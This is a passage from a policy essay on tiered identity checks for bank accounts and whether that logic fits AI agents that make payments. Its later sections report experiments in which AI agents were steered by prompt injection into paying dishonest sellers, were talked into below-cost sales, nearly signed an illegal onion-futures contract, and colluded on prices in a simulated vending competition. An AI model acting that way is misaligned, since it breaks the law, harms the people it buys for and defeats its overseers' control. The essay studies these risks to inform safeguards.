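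Some schemes set a deadline for completing fuller identity checks. Mexico's second level let customers open an account remotely with basic details, but the bank had to complete a fuller check within 24 months, according to the Atlanta Fed. In Malaysia, customers can start opening an account at a shop or post office acting as a bank's agent, but must visit a main branch within a few months to finish the checks. Halim and Basu (2024), in *Customer Due Diligence and Financial Inclusion in Malaysia*, object that this brings back the difficulty the agents were supposed to remove. From the village of Kampung Mat Daling, the nearest branch is almost 128 kilometres away, and the boat trip alone takes four to five hours.

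Halim and Basu would let customers keep a limited account indefinitely and ask for further checks only when they wanted to exceed its limits. By then they might be better able to afford the trip. Under a deadline, even customers with tiny balances have to make the trip, and a high rate of completed checks might only mean that those who didn't complete them had lost their accounts.

### Why banks decline to use lighter checks

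Malaysia's central bank has told banks to consider accepting refugees who present a United Nations document, such as the card issued by its refugee agency. Halim and Basu report that banks still refuse the card, even though the agency has repeatedly described its security features and the low risk of misuse. About 180,000 refugees live in the country. Halim and Basu offer a legal analysis and did not measure how many refugees would open accounts if banks accepted the card, but the case shows that banks may keep refusing a document after a regulator permits it.

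They also find a fault in the rules that helps explain the banks' caution. Malaysia lets banks collect less information from low-risk customers without limiting their accounts, so a bank that accepted a refugee on light checks would be giving an unfamiliar customer a full account. Halim and Basu want a capped entry-level account instead.

Lighter checks, unlike caps, reduce the cost of checking a customer. Suppose an account earns a bank $2 a year. At the Indian costs, a $15 check would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, and a $0.50 check would take three months. Lighter checks do much less to reduce the risk of a fine.

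Gelb argues that unclear rules and unpredictable penalties make both regulators and banks avoid risk. The bank is ultimately responsible, and it may not learn whether its checks were adequate until after something has gone wrong. He compares customer checks with a fingerprint scanner, which can admit an impostor or reject a legitimate user and should be set according to the harm from each mistake. In his view, financial rules give too little weight to wrongful rejections. A bank can expect punishment for admitting a money launderer but rarely for turning away an honest customer, so it has good reason to reject too many people. Shops and banks would have the same incentive if a scheme for AI agents merely permitted them to accept unfamiliar agents.

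Banks make excessive checks for reasons besides fear of punishment. Gelb and Castrillon cite a 2011 survey of South African banks, in which de Koker and Symington found that excessive checks were due partly to uncertainty about the rules, inexperienced compliance officers and corporate culture. Banks also used the information for marketing, and it could help them decide whom to lend to. Some banks may use paperwork to screen out poor customers they do not want. In Colombia, banks were reluctant to open accounts for people receiving government payments because they did not see them as a profitable market.

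Regulators can get around such banks by letting other firms compete for the same people. Gelb and Castrillon note that mobile money in Ghana and Tanzania grew very rapidly only once non-banks could issue it. When phone companies in Mexico asked to offer mobile banking, the banks opposed them, and mobile-money customers ended up needing bank accounts. A phone operator that handles huge numbers of tiny payments can make money from customers a bank would regard as a cost.

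## Did the limits contain abuse?

Supporters of tiered accounts also claim that the limits keep abuse small enough to tolerate. This is harder to test than the claim about inclusion, because people don't report money laundering in household surveys. Limits have probably restricted what a criminal could do with any one account, at least where providers enforced them. There is much less evidence that they restricted total abuse, and both Nigeria and the European Union have since tightened the rules for the products that require the fewest identity checks.

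### What a limit restricts

A cumulative limit caps what one account can hold or move, and it also blocks the simplest way of splitting a large sum. To avoid a check on large payments, criminals may break one payment into several smaller ones, a practice investigators call structuring or smurfing. Under a monthly limit, ten small payments use up as much of the allowance as one large payment of the same total. A launderer can still split the sum across several accounts, as customers could under Ghana's rules.

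Even the limit on a single account works only if the provider's software applies it. *CBN Tiered KYC Requirements* (Lawal, 2022), a guide from the identity-checking firm Youverify, says the most common fault examiners find is a limit that exists in written policy but not in code. Youverify sells software that fixes this fault, so it may overstate the problem. But Nigeria's central bank ordered strict compliance with the limits in 2023, ten years after it introduced the tiers, so some providers had probably been lax.

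The World Bank's *Determining value limits for DFS subject to SDD* suggests that regulators test whether the limited account, with its lighter checks, carries a lower risk of abuse than the ordinary account. If it does not, regulators should change the controls and assess the account again. The paper suggests looking at the average size of the transactions that banks report as suspicious, and asking investigators how many criminals would patiently launder money within the limits, although investigators can answer only from the criminals they have come across.

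### Nigeria's lowest tier

Nigeria's lowest tier originally relied almost entirely on its limits to contain abuse, because nobody verified the customer's details. In April 2023 the central bank told banks to freeze accounts that had no verified identity number. According to ITEdgeNews' *CBN restates plans to freeze bank accounts without BVN, NIN*, the central bank wanted to clean up the sector and reduce growing fraud.

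The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023), dated 1 December, required every level 1 account to have either a bank verification number, which identifies a customer across Nigerian banks, or a national identification number. Higher levels needed both. The circular gives financial stability as the reason for the stronger checks and contains no figures on how often criminals had abused level 1 accounts.

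Providers had to block accounts with neither number, immediately if they were empty and from 1 March 2024 if they held money. The block stopped withdrawals as well as deposits, so an honest customer with neither number could not withdraw her savings until she obtained one. For each new customer, the provider had to use the number to look up her name and date of birth in the official database, and stop if they did not match what she had said. The central bank also banned "placeholder" numbers, presumably because some staff had been entering dummy ones.

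Providers also had to record each account in a shared industry database, under the holder's identifier, within 24 hours of assigning an account number. This probably matters as much as the identity check for stopping one person from holding many accounts. A bank can use a verified number to confirm that a customer is a real person, but the database can also show that she has accounts at nine banks. The circular set no combined limit across a person's accounts, so she could still use nine allowances, but an investigator could now find the accounts.

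National fraud figures may not show the effect of the limits. Nairametrics' *Bank customers lose N134.48 billion to fraud in six years* (2026) gives the central bank's totals for losses, which rose from 11.61 billion naira in 2020 to 17.67 billion in 2023, jumped to 52.26 billion in 2024, and fell to 25.85 billion in 2025. The central bank credits the fall to stricter regulation, better monitoring and cooperation within the industry.

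However, a single internal fraud involving 30 billion naira accounts for most of the 2024 peak. If the full amount was counted as a loss, other losses in 2024 came to 22.26 billion naira. The 2025 total was 16% higher than that, before allowing for inflation. On that assumption, losses apart from this fraud did not fall in the first full year after the freeze.

The totals would be a poor test in any case, because the central bank breaks them down by channel, such as cash machines or websites, and not by the tier of the account that received the stolen money. Large frauds also dominate the totals, so criminals could have abused small accounts heavily without changing them much. Excluding the internal case, the average loss in 2024 was roughly 320,000 naira, more than the 300,000 that a level 1 account could hold.

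Reporting may have changed too. Premier Oiwoh, who heads Nigeria's interbank settlement system, expressed concern that fraud reports fell by 34% in the last quarter of 2025, according to News Central's *Nigeria’s Digital Payment Fraud Drops in 2025*. He said most fraudsters trick their victims into cooperating, and that dishonest insiders pose the greatest risk. An identity check on level 1 customers would do little to stop either, although it might make it harder for thieves to find an account to receive the money.

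Verification also failed to keep out false customers. 21st Century Chronicle describes accounts that criminals opened with stolen identities. One person, whose own selfie was used for verification, operated them all. It also describes a corporate account that fraudsters opened on 30 July 2024 with doctored documents and a real company's registration number. The account received 335 million naira from fraud that same day.

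Nigeria's tiers cover only individuals. Companies must go through full due diligence whatever the size of their transactions, so the corporate account had supposedly passed the heavier checks. Yet in one day it took in as much money as 1,100 level 1 accounts could hold. This is good evidence for the value of limits, because a limit still restricts the account when the identity check has failed.

Nigeria's central bank has since added limits for verified customers as well. In a March 2026 circular, it required providers to apply temporary transaction limits to new activations, tie each mobile app to a particular device, and check that a live person is present when someone opens an account online, all from 1 July (Central Bank of Nigeria, 2026). A second circular issued the same day restricted bank verification numbers to people aged 18 and over (Central Bank of Nigeria, 2026). As Lawal points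 out, accounts for students and other minors now need a different way of identifying the holder.

### Mule accounts in India

A unique identifier makes it hard for one person to open fifty accounts, but fifty people whose identities the bank has checked correctly can still each lend out one. In India, where banks can verify customers through Aadhaar, the central bank was still warning the public in June 2026 not to let others move money through their accounts. Mirza (2026), in *Easy Money Can Lead To Jail*, reports that fraudsters often offer easy money in return.

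Bank staff can also be involved. TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026) reproduces a government answer to India's parliament about arrests at RBL Bank. In July 2025, police in Surat arrested seven employees and one former employee for allegedly helping to source mule accounts in return for money. Stricter paperwork would not have stopped them if they were the ones responsible for checking it.

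The Indian authorities have responded mainly by monitoring how people use their accounts. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, introduced MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning tool for detecting mule accounts, and 26 banks were using it by March 2026. Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* reports the bank's governor as saying that the tool detects 20,000 such accounts a month. The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts* reports that the government's cybercrime centre agreed in May 2026 to share intelligence from its registry of suspects to improve the tool.

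Detection helps victims only if the bank acts before the money leaves. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank proposed letting banks immediately hold sums linked to fraud and giving customers 20 days to explain the transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Trivedi (2026), in *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*, notes that a hold could last up to 60 days under the draft. The Reserve Bank changed the draft and issued final rules on 27 November. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that the rules cover six categories of bank and allow holds on a particular amount or a whole account. Holding only the suspicious amount would let an innocent customer keep paying her rent.

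The governor's figure amounts to 240,000 accounts a year, but it does not show whether these were mostly limited or ordinary accounts, or how much money went through them. When journalists asked how many mule accounts the tool had identified and how many of those accounts the banks had acted on, the Reserve Bank refused to answer. The Reserve Bank said that it held the information in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests, MediaNama (2025) reports. A member of parliament later asked for the number of accounts identified and frozen over three years, by bank and by state. The government described the tool in its answer but gave no numbers.

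### Anonymous prepaid cards in the European Union

European regulators allowed anonymous prepaid cards, a lowest tier that required no identification, and have reduced their permitted uses twice. The Paypers, a payments news site, lists the limits in the 2015 rules, and the European Commission's *Factsheet AMLD* lists the main limits from 2018. The last row shows the rules that take effect on 10 July 2027.

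| Rules adopted | Most a customer could use anonymously | Separate limit online | Cash withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | €250, or up to €500 on cards usable in only one country | None listed | Up to €100 |
| 2018 | €150 | €50 | Up to €50 |
| 2024 | €150, on cards that cannot be reloaded | None listed | Not allowed |

Terrorism prompted the first reduction. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/843* (2018) says that prepaid cards have legitimate uses and help with inclusion, but calls anonymous ones "easy to use in financing terrorist attacks and logistics". French officials had said that prepaid cards helped to fund the Paris attacks of November 2015. When the Commission proposed the change in 2016, it was unclear how the attackers had used the cards, according to FinTech Futures' *EC AML Proposal Would Ban Anonymous Use of Prepaid Cards Online*.

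The Commission originally wanted to ban all anonymous online payments. According to the legal blog PayTechLaw, data-protection advocates and others objected, and the parties settled on €50 in 2018. That figure looks more like a political compromise than a limit based on estimates of how much abuse would occur at each level.

A low limit is also less effective against terrorism than against laundering. Laundering €100,000 would take 400 cards holding €250 each, or 667 holding €150 each. But an attacker might only need to rent a car or book a room, which could cost less than the limit. The harm from an attack depends little on the amount spent, so cutting the limit by 40% may reduce that harm by much less than 40%.

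The Commission's proposal for the newest rules removed the exemption for low-value cards. The retailers' association EuroCommerce objected in *Will low value gift cards survive the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2023) that the exemption worked well, already required proof of low risk, and gave people with little access to banks a way to pay electronically. *Recommendations on AMLR E-Money Exemption* (2023), a joint position from several trade associations, added that payments with these cards still leave an electronic trail. Both groups had a commercial interest in keeping the exemption, and their arguments don't show how much abuse took place.

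Legislators kept a narrower exemption. *Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), Article 19 of the European Union's new regulation, lets supervisors waive identity checks on a card that holds no more than €150 and cannot be reloaded. The customer can spend the balance only with the issuer or within a network of service providers, and cannot exchange it for cash or cryptocurrency. The issuer must still monitor transactions for suspicious activity. The exemption seems to fit a shop's gift card better than a card that works almost anywhere.

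Article 19 also covers split payments. Firms must check a customer who makes a one-off transaction of €10,000 or more, and they must add together linked transactions, those with a similar origin, destination and purpose over a period. A firm can add together only the transactions it sees.

### Payments just under a threshold

Researchers can look for evasion without knowing who the criminals are. If a check applies to payments of $1,000 or more, people who want to avoid it will make slightly smaller payments. There should then be unusually many payments just below $1,000, a pattern economists call bunching.

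*How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi 2025) used this method on 22 cryptocurrency exchanges, which publish their trades. It covered trades between cryptocurrencies and ordinary money from July to early September 2020. Some countries required exchanges to screen customers only for transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Others required them to screen everyone, and some had no rules yet. Nershi grouped trades by size into $10 bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number of trades in the bands away from the threshold. She used the curve to estimate how many trades to expect in the $100 just below the threshold.

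Exchanges with a threshold had significantly more trades there than expected in five of the six kinds of trade Nershi could test. She found no such excess where exchanges screened everybody or nobody. The size of the effect is less clear. Nershi describes it as two to eight times the expected number of trades, but her formula divides the total excess across ten $10 bands by the expected number in only one. Dividing by the expected number in all ten gives an excess of roughly 20% to 80%.

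A second test came on 10 July 2020, when the British Virgin Islands regulator introduced screening at $1,000. Nershi compared trades on exchanges there with trades on unregulated exchanges, before and after the change. Among Bitcoin trades within about $250 of the threshold, the share in the $10 band just below it rose by 7.6 percentage points more on the British Virgin Islands exchanges than on the unregulated ones. An average band would hold 2% of these trades. She found no similar rise just below $500 or $1,500, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the increase. But she had only nine days of data from before the change, and calls the result suggestive rather than definitive.

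The trades just below the threshold were not necessarily criminal, since some customers may have wanted privacy or not wanted to upload a passport. But the study shows that people respond to a threshold they know about, and that exchanges that were supposed to look for this pattern had not stopped it.

Criminals seem less able to exploit a threshold they don't know. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) applied a similar method to Spar Nord, a Danish bank that keeps its alert thresholds secret. They examined about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, and found no bunching below either threshold. The bank later dropped one threshold, and transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ detectably from those in the same month a year later.

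Jensen and colleagues tried the test on simulated data with artificial smurfing added. It always detected smurfing that affected 0.5% of transactions, but often missed it at 0.1%. Jensen worked for the bank, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data are confidential. The result suggests that the thresholds had not leaked. It does not show that little laundering took place, because launderers who did not know the thresholds could not have aimed just below them.

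The limits on a tiered account can't be secret, since customers need to know what they may spend. Honest customers will make payments at or just below a limit, for example to pay a large bill over two days, so bunching there is weaker evidence of evasion than bunching below a screening threshold. A provider can still keep its monitoring rules secret. Nershi suggests screening transactions at random, with a probability that depends on their size. If a provider screened one small payment in 20, someone who split a sum into 50 small payments would have a 92% chance of being screened at least once, while a customer who made a single small payment would have a 5% chance.

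### Small sums or a unique identity?

The lowest tiers may have stayed low-risk because the sums were small. Few professional launderers would use an account that holds a few hundred dollars when a false company can receive 335 million naira in a day. European legislators accepted a version of this argument when they kept the exemption for €150 cards. If this explanation is right, Nigeria's identity requirement shut out people without papers for little gain in security.

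The opposing view is that small accounts are safe only if each is tied to a unique person, because otherwise one person can open hundreds of them. Nigeria's central bank acted on this view, although it did not publish evidence that people were opening accounts in bulk.

The first view is more convincing where opening each account takes effort. A person who must visit an agent and have her photograph taken can't easily do so 500 times. When people can open accounts remotely in a few minutes, a unique identifier matters much more. It isn't sufficient, as India's mule accounts show, but with one in place a criminal needs a willing holder or a stolen identity for each extra account. That raises the criminal's costs and involves more people who might talk to the police.

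Criminals may also have left small accounts alone because they had easier options. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of US suspicious-activity reports, found that structuring rose significantly when many cash-heavy businesses closed in spring 2020. It attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing illegal cash with those businesses' takings and turned to splitting deposits when they no longer could. A tier with little abuse today might attract more if regulators made other routes harder.

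Choosing between the two views would require figures that regulators either don't collect or don't publish: how many accounts in each tier criminals used, how much money passed through each before anyone noticed, and how many belonged to the same person or group. Even these figures would cover only detected abuse. Suppose criminals use 1,000 small accounts one year and banks find 200 of them. If criminals use only 600 the next year but banks find 300 with a better tool, the official count rises even though the number of accounts used by criminals has fallen by 40%. A regulator could get a better estimate by investigating a random sample of accounts in each tier, including those that had raised no suspicion.

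## Does the case for letting people in carry over to AI agents?

The case for tiered bank accounts carries over only partly to AI agents. It has four premises: turning people away harms them; it pushes their money into channels nobody can watch; most of them pose little risk, which a bank can assess; and small limits keep the remaining mistakes tolerable. The premise about harm is the weakest for agents, because software has no wages to receive or savings to protect. The premise about small limits is the strongest, at least for a single agent, but it can fail when thousands of agents running on the same model make the same mistake at once.

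### Who loses when a bank refuses an agent?

A person without an account may have to carry her wages home in cash and spend a day travelling to pay a bill. An agent has no such needs. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that the legal principal is still a person or an institution, even when software picks the supplier and starts the payment. Any harm from refusing an agent therefore falls on the principal, who usually already has an account to fund the agent from. If a bank refused the grocery assistant, the household could still order the milk.

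The household would lose some convenience and perhaps some money. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, imagines a customer whose assistant checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Someone who leaves $5,000 in an account that pays no interest, instead of a savings account at 4%, gives up $200 a year. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that agents could also improve financial inclusion by making it easier to compare fees and terms. But a tier for agents would not help the woman with only a phone number unless she already had a bank account for the agent to use.

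Banks may also have reasons other than risk to refuse agents. Davidovic and Tourpe note that agents could keep moving deposits to whichever account pays most, which would end the profit banks make from customers who never switch. Part of the $200 the customer gives up goes to her bank. A bank's refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is dangerous.

A better argument for the premise is that fixed costs can shut out small developers and the people they serve. Suppose a developer builds a voice-operated shopping agent for 500 blind customers who speak a language that the large companies ignore. If a card network accepts only agents that have passed a $20,000 security review, the review costs $40 per customer. For a company with 10 million users, it costs a fifth of a cent per user. These figures are invented, but similar fixed costs lead banks to turn away people with $30 to deposit.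 If the developer couldn't afford the review, the blind customers would still have their bank accounts but would lose the only agent that lets them shop without help.

People who have to use a worse agent may not notice that they get worse deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office marketplace in December 2025, where agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, traded the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical purchase. Yet employees rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

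The experiment measured the effect of a weaker model, not of exclusion, and a small developer can often build on a large company's model. But it suggests that a network could narrow people's choice of agents, and leave them materially worse off, without receiving many complaints. That is a reason to keep entry cheap for small developers. Having fewer agents to choose from is still a less serious harm than having nowhere to receive a salary, and competition law might deal with it as well as a tier would.

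### Are hidden agents like cash?

People whom banks refuse often turn to cash, which leaves investigators little to follow. An agent that a bank refuses can instead pose as its owner or pay with cryptocurrency.

Some shopping agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, already use websites much as a person would (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). If the owner gives the agent a password, the bank may see only an ordinary login. Gorelov warns that frequent automatic transfers can confuse systems for detecting fraud and money laundering, because those systems were designed around human habits. The warning is plausible, but Gorelov gives no figures for how many agents log in this way or how many false alarms they cause.

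This hides much less than cash, because the bank still records the amount and the payee and has already verified the account holder. But the bank doesn't know that software chose the payment, so it cannot apply a separate limit to the agent. The password may also let the agent do everything its owner can do, so a household that meant to delegate $150 a week for groceries may have exposed its savings. Davidovic and Tourpe add that any outside service holding such credentials becomes an attractive target for thieves.

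Borrowed logins also create a problem that tiered accounts for people don't have. For a person without papers, the alternative to a low-tier account is cash, and the account is often better. But an agent's owner who finds a limit of, say, $100 a week inconvenient may leave the agent undeclared, which lets it spend whatever is in the account. A bank would have to make it harder to disguise agents, or offer owners something in return for declaring them, such as a refund when the agent makes a mistake.

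Gong explains that software cannot simply become a customer in regulated finance, where it would face account opening, screening and decisions about liability. A program can use a cryptocurrency wallet without meeting these requirements or borrowing a person's login, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend from it. Gong therefore expects the most immediate experiments to take place in cryptocurrency. This prediction about where developers will go supports the claim that exclusion moves activity elsewhere, but it does not measure how many agents banks have turned away.

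AI agents already make payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase started. When an agent requests data that costs money, the server replies with payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request without needing a person's approval. These payments often use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The survey also cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million for deals between agents on one platform that had no escrow or means of verification. Stripe's agent orders over one long weekend came to roughly six times as much.

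Exclusion explains only part of this. With x402, an agent can buy a single piece of data from a company it has never dealt with, without either side setting up a billing account. Some developers would want that even if every bank accepted agents. Stripe helped write a similar protocol, so agents that pay in stablecoins have not necessarily left the established payment industry.

Stablecoin payments are also easier to trace than cash, because a public ledger records each transfer. In October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI then published the addresses that held the money and watched the thieves convert most of it into Ethereum's currency. The thieves made thousands of seemingly automated transfers to hide where the money had come from.

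Payments on a public ledger are visible, but the person behind the wallet often isn't. When an agent uses a borrowed login, the bank knows whose login it is but not that an agent is involved. The argument from cash is therefore weaker for agents, but it still partly applies, because in both cases a supervisor would lack the information to link the payment to an agent, its principal and a limit.

### Can anyone tell which agents are low-risk?

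The claim that most excluded people are low-risk is based on the fact that most people without identity papers are ordinary people. That reasoning doesn't carry over to unfamiliar agents, and no survey appears to have sampled them and counted how many cause losses. The available evidence comes from experiments on a few well-known models.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the longest-running example, a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, first had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In a second phase, newer models had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

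Those results provide little evidence about unsupervised spending, because the agent had no access to a payment interface and had to ask a person before buying anything. It was also still easy to persuade. Anthropic added a second agent as a manager to impose discipline, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

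In the office marketplace, no employee could approve or stop a deal once trading began. In the run that counted, the 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Employees were broadly satisfied, though one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. But the employees were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so agents may not do as well when dealing with a fraudster.

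Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested agents against dishonest sellers. In their simulated market, agents acting for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 businesses, asked about prices and services, and paid for orders with simulated money. The researchers ran each experiment five times. In one experiment, some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an AI model in text it will read.

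Resistance varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic, while prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two smaller open models send all the payments to the dishonest business. A bank could therefore judge an agent's risk better if it knew which model the agent used and had test results for that model.

But a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Bansal and colleagues also measured how much customers gained from their orders, net of what they paid, and compared agents that received three search results with agents that received 100. The longer list reduced the gain by 44% for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, but by only 4.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o fell for the dishonest sellers but coped best with a long list, a difference that a single safety score would hide.

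These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones are more capable. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026, Andon Labs' vending machine had led to shops and cafés run by AI. The company also tests models by having them run a simulated vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one version of the test includes hostile suppliers and delays, and averages each model's score over five runs.

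In simulation results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also began to coordinate their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing is illegal for competing firms in many countries, so a bank that judged these agents only by their profits would have missed a serious legal risk.

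Testing can therefore support part of the premise by measuring how a particular model behaves under particular conditions, which should include people trying to cheat it. These experiments don't support the broader claim that most unfamiliar agents are low-risk, because the researchers chose the models, wrote the instructions and controlled the tools. An unknown developer's agent may use the same model with careless instructions.

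Even an accurate assessment can become useless if someone hijacks the agent. The attackers behind the Binance theft first got access through fake job interviews. Binance says they then used one of its internal AI tools to reach other systems, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also concluded that the company's AI tools had become part of the attack.

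The tool may have worked well for Binance's staff until then. It was useful to the attackers because of what it could reach, and a long record of good behaviour would not have changed that. The case is only a loose parallel, since this was a workplace tool and not a shopping agent, but an agent that can spend its owner's money would be an obvious target for the same reason. Someone can also trick or coerce an honest person into misusing her account, but an agent reads text from strangers all day as part of its work, and any of that text could contain an attack.

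### What a small limit can contain

If nobody can be sure which agents are safe, the spending limit has to provide most of the protection, as it did in the office marketplace. Agents there had $100 for each of 69 employees, which put only $6,900 of starting budget at risk, however badly they traded. The loss at the newspaper's shop was also small enough for its backers to treat as a lesson. Andon Labs' co-founder told NBC News that the early vending agents did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, PYMNTS reports. A fixed limit outside the model would have stopped them whether or not they understood.

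A spending limit covers only payments, though, and an agent can do harm in other ways. In the second phase of the office shop, an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery. The manager agent was ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. Signing would have cost nothing, so no payment limit would have applied, but if onions had then reached $0.95 a pound, the shop would have owed $120. The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them it was illegal.

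The Binance attackers used the AI tool to gain access, so a spending cap on the tool would not have prevented the theft. An agent's tier would have to limit which systems it can enter and what commitments it can make, as well as how much it can spend.

A spending limit makes speed less of a problem for a single agent. The grocery assistant cannot spend more than $150 in any seven days, however fast it buys. But the allowance renews, so if the assistant starts buying from a fraudulent shop and the household checks its statement only once a month, the loss could reach $750 in a 31-day month. A person buying for herself would probably notice after the first order failed to arrive.

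Speed matters more to a provider that handles many agents at once. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for large or risky payments, but warn against relying on people alone when time is short or failures come in clusters. Suppose a provider has a million agents and 1% of them need approval within the same hour. If each decision takes two minutes, the provider would need more than 330 reviewers for that hour. With fewer, some payments would be delayed, which Davidovic and Tourpe note can leave other parties short of money they were expecting.

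### When many agents make the same mistake

Banks that offer tiered accounts can rely on averages because one customer's dishonesty usually has little to do with another's. But a million households may use AI assistants that run on the same model, and those assistants would all share its flaws.

Suppose each of a million agents has a weekly limit of $100 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the full amount each week. The expected loss is $100,000 a week. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total usually strays from its average, is only about $3,160. The provider would lose between $90,000 and $110,000 in almost every week, so it could plan for the losses.

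If all the agents fail together or not at all, the average loss with the same limit on each agent is still $100,000 a week. But the provider would lose nothing in 999 weeks out of 1,000, on average, and $100 million in the other.

Real agents would fall somewhere in between. For *n* agents that each lose an amount *L* with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the total loss is

*L* × √[*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)]

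where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two agents. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always fail together. With the figures above, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $3,160 to about $316,000, a hundredfold increase. Two agents with so small a correlation would look almost independent to anyone who compared them, so a provider could easily underestimate the danger.

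There is some evidence that agents share mistakes. Anthropic found that the manager agent in its shop had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper agent, and attributed this to both running on the same model. Having a second copy of a model approve the first one's purchases may therefore add little protection.

Using different models would help only with the mistakes they do not share. In the Microsoft experiments, every model accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but the result shows that models from competing companies can have the same weakness.

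Even payments that stay within each agent's mandate can cause trouble if they all happen together. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents with similar models and goals might pay at the same moment or by the same route. Banks would need more cash at that moment, and some payments could be late or fail.

A fraudster could exploit a weakness that many agents share without breaking any agent's limit. If a fake shop replied faster than honest shops and took a $62 order from each of 10,000 households, it would collect $620,000 while every agent stayed under its $150 weekly limit. To limit such losses, a provider would also need to cap the combined amount that all agents can pay a new shop, and the combined amount that agents running on the same model can spend in a day.

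## How can an agent be identified, and whose agent is it?

A provider can cap the combined spending of all agents on one model only if it knows which model each agent uses. To refund a household, it has to know whose agent made the payment. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he describes it as unresolved who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

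### What there is to identify

When the grocery assistant sends an order, a shop might want to identify any of five things. The model is the trained AI system that works out what to buy. A running copy is one use of that model, with its own task and memory, and may exist for only a few seconds. The product is the model plus the instructions and tools a developer built around it. The operator is the company that runs the product, and the principal is the household.

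Knowing an agent's model, product, account or principal often reveals little about the others. Millions of households may use the same model through hundreds of products, and an operator can replace the model without renaming the product. Gong adds that one account may host several agents with different permissions, and one agent may act for several principals.

What the bank needs to identify depends on its purpose. To recover a loss, it needs to identify the principal or the operator. To judge how well the assistant shops, it needs to identify the product and the model version. To stop an order in progress, it may need to identify the particular running copy.

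### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (2026), by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. In 2030, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

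When several copies of a model work on a task, it can be unclear how many agents took part. The copies might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as many because each had its own task. Some copies share only a model, while others also share instructions and memories. Agents built on different companies' models can also work together closely. Some agents last for seconds, while others run for years, and an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Examining the model's internal numbers doesn't show how many agents there are, because researchers cannot yet reliably read its goals from them.

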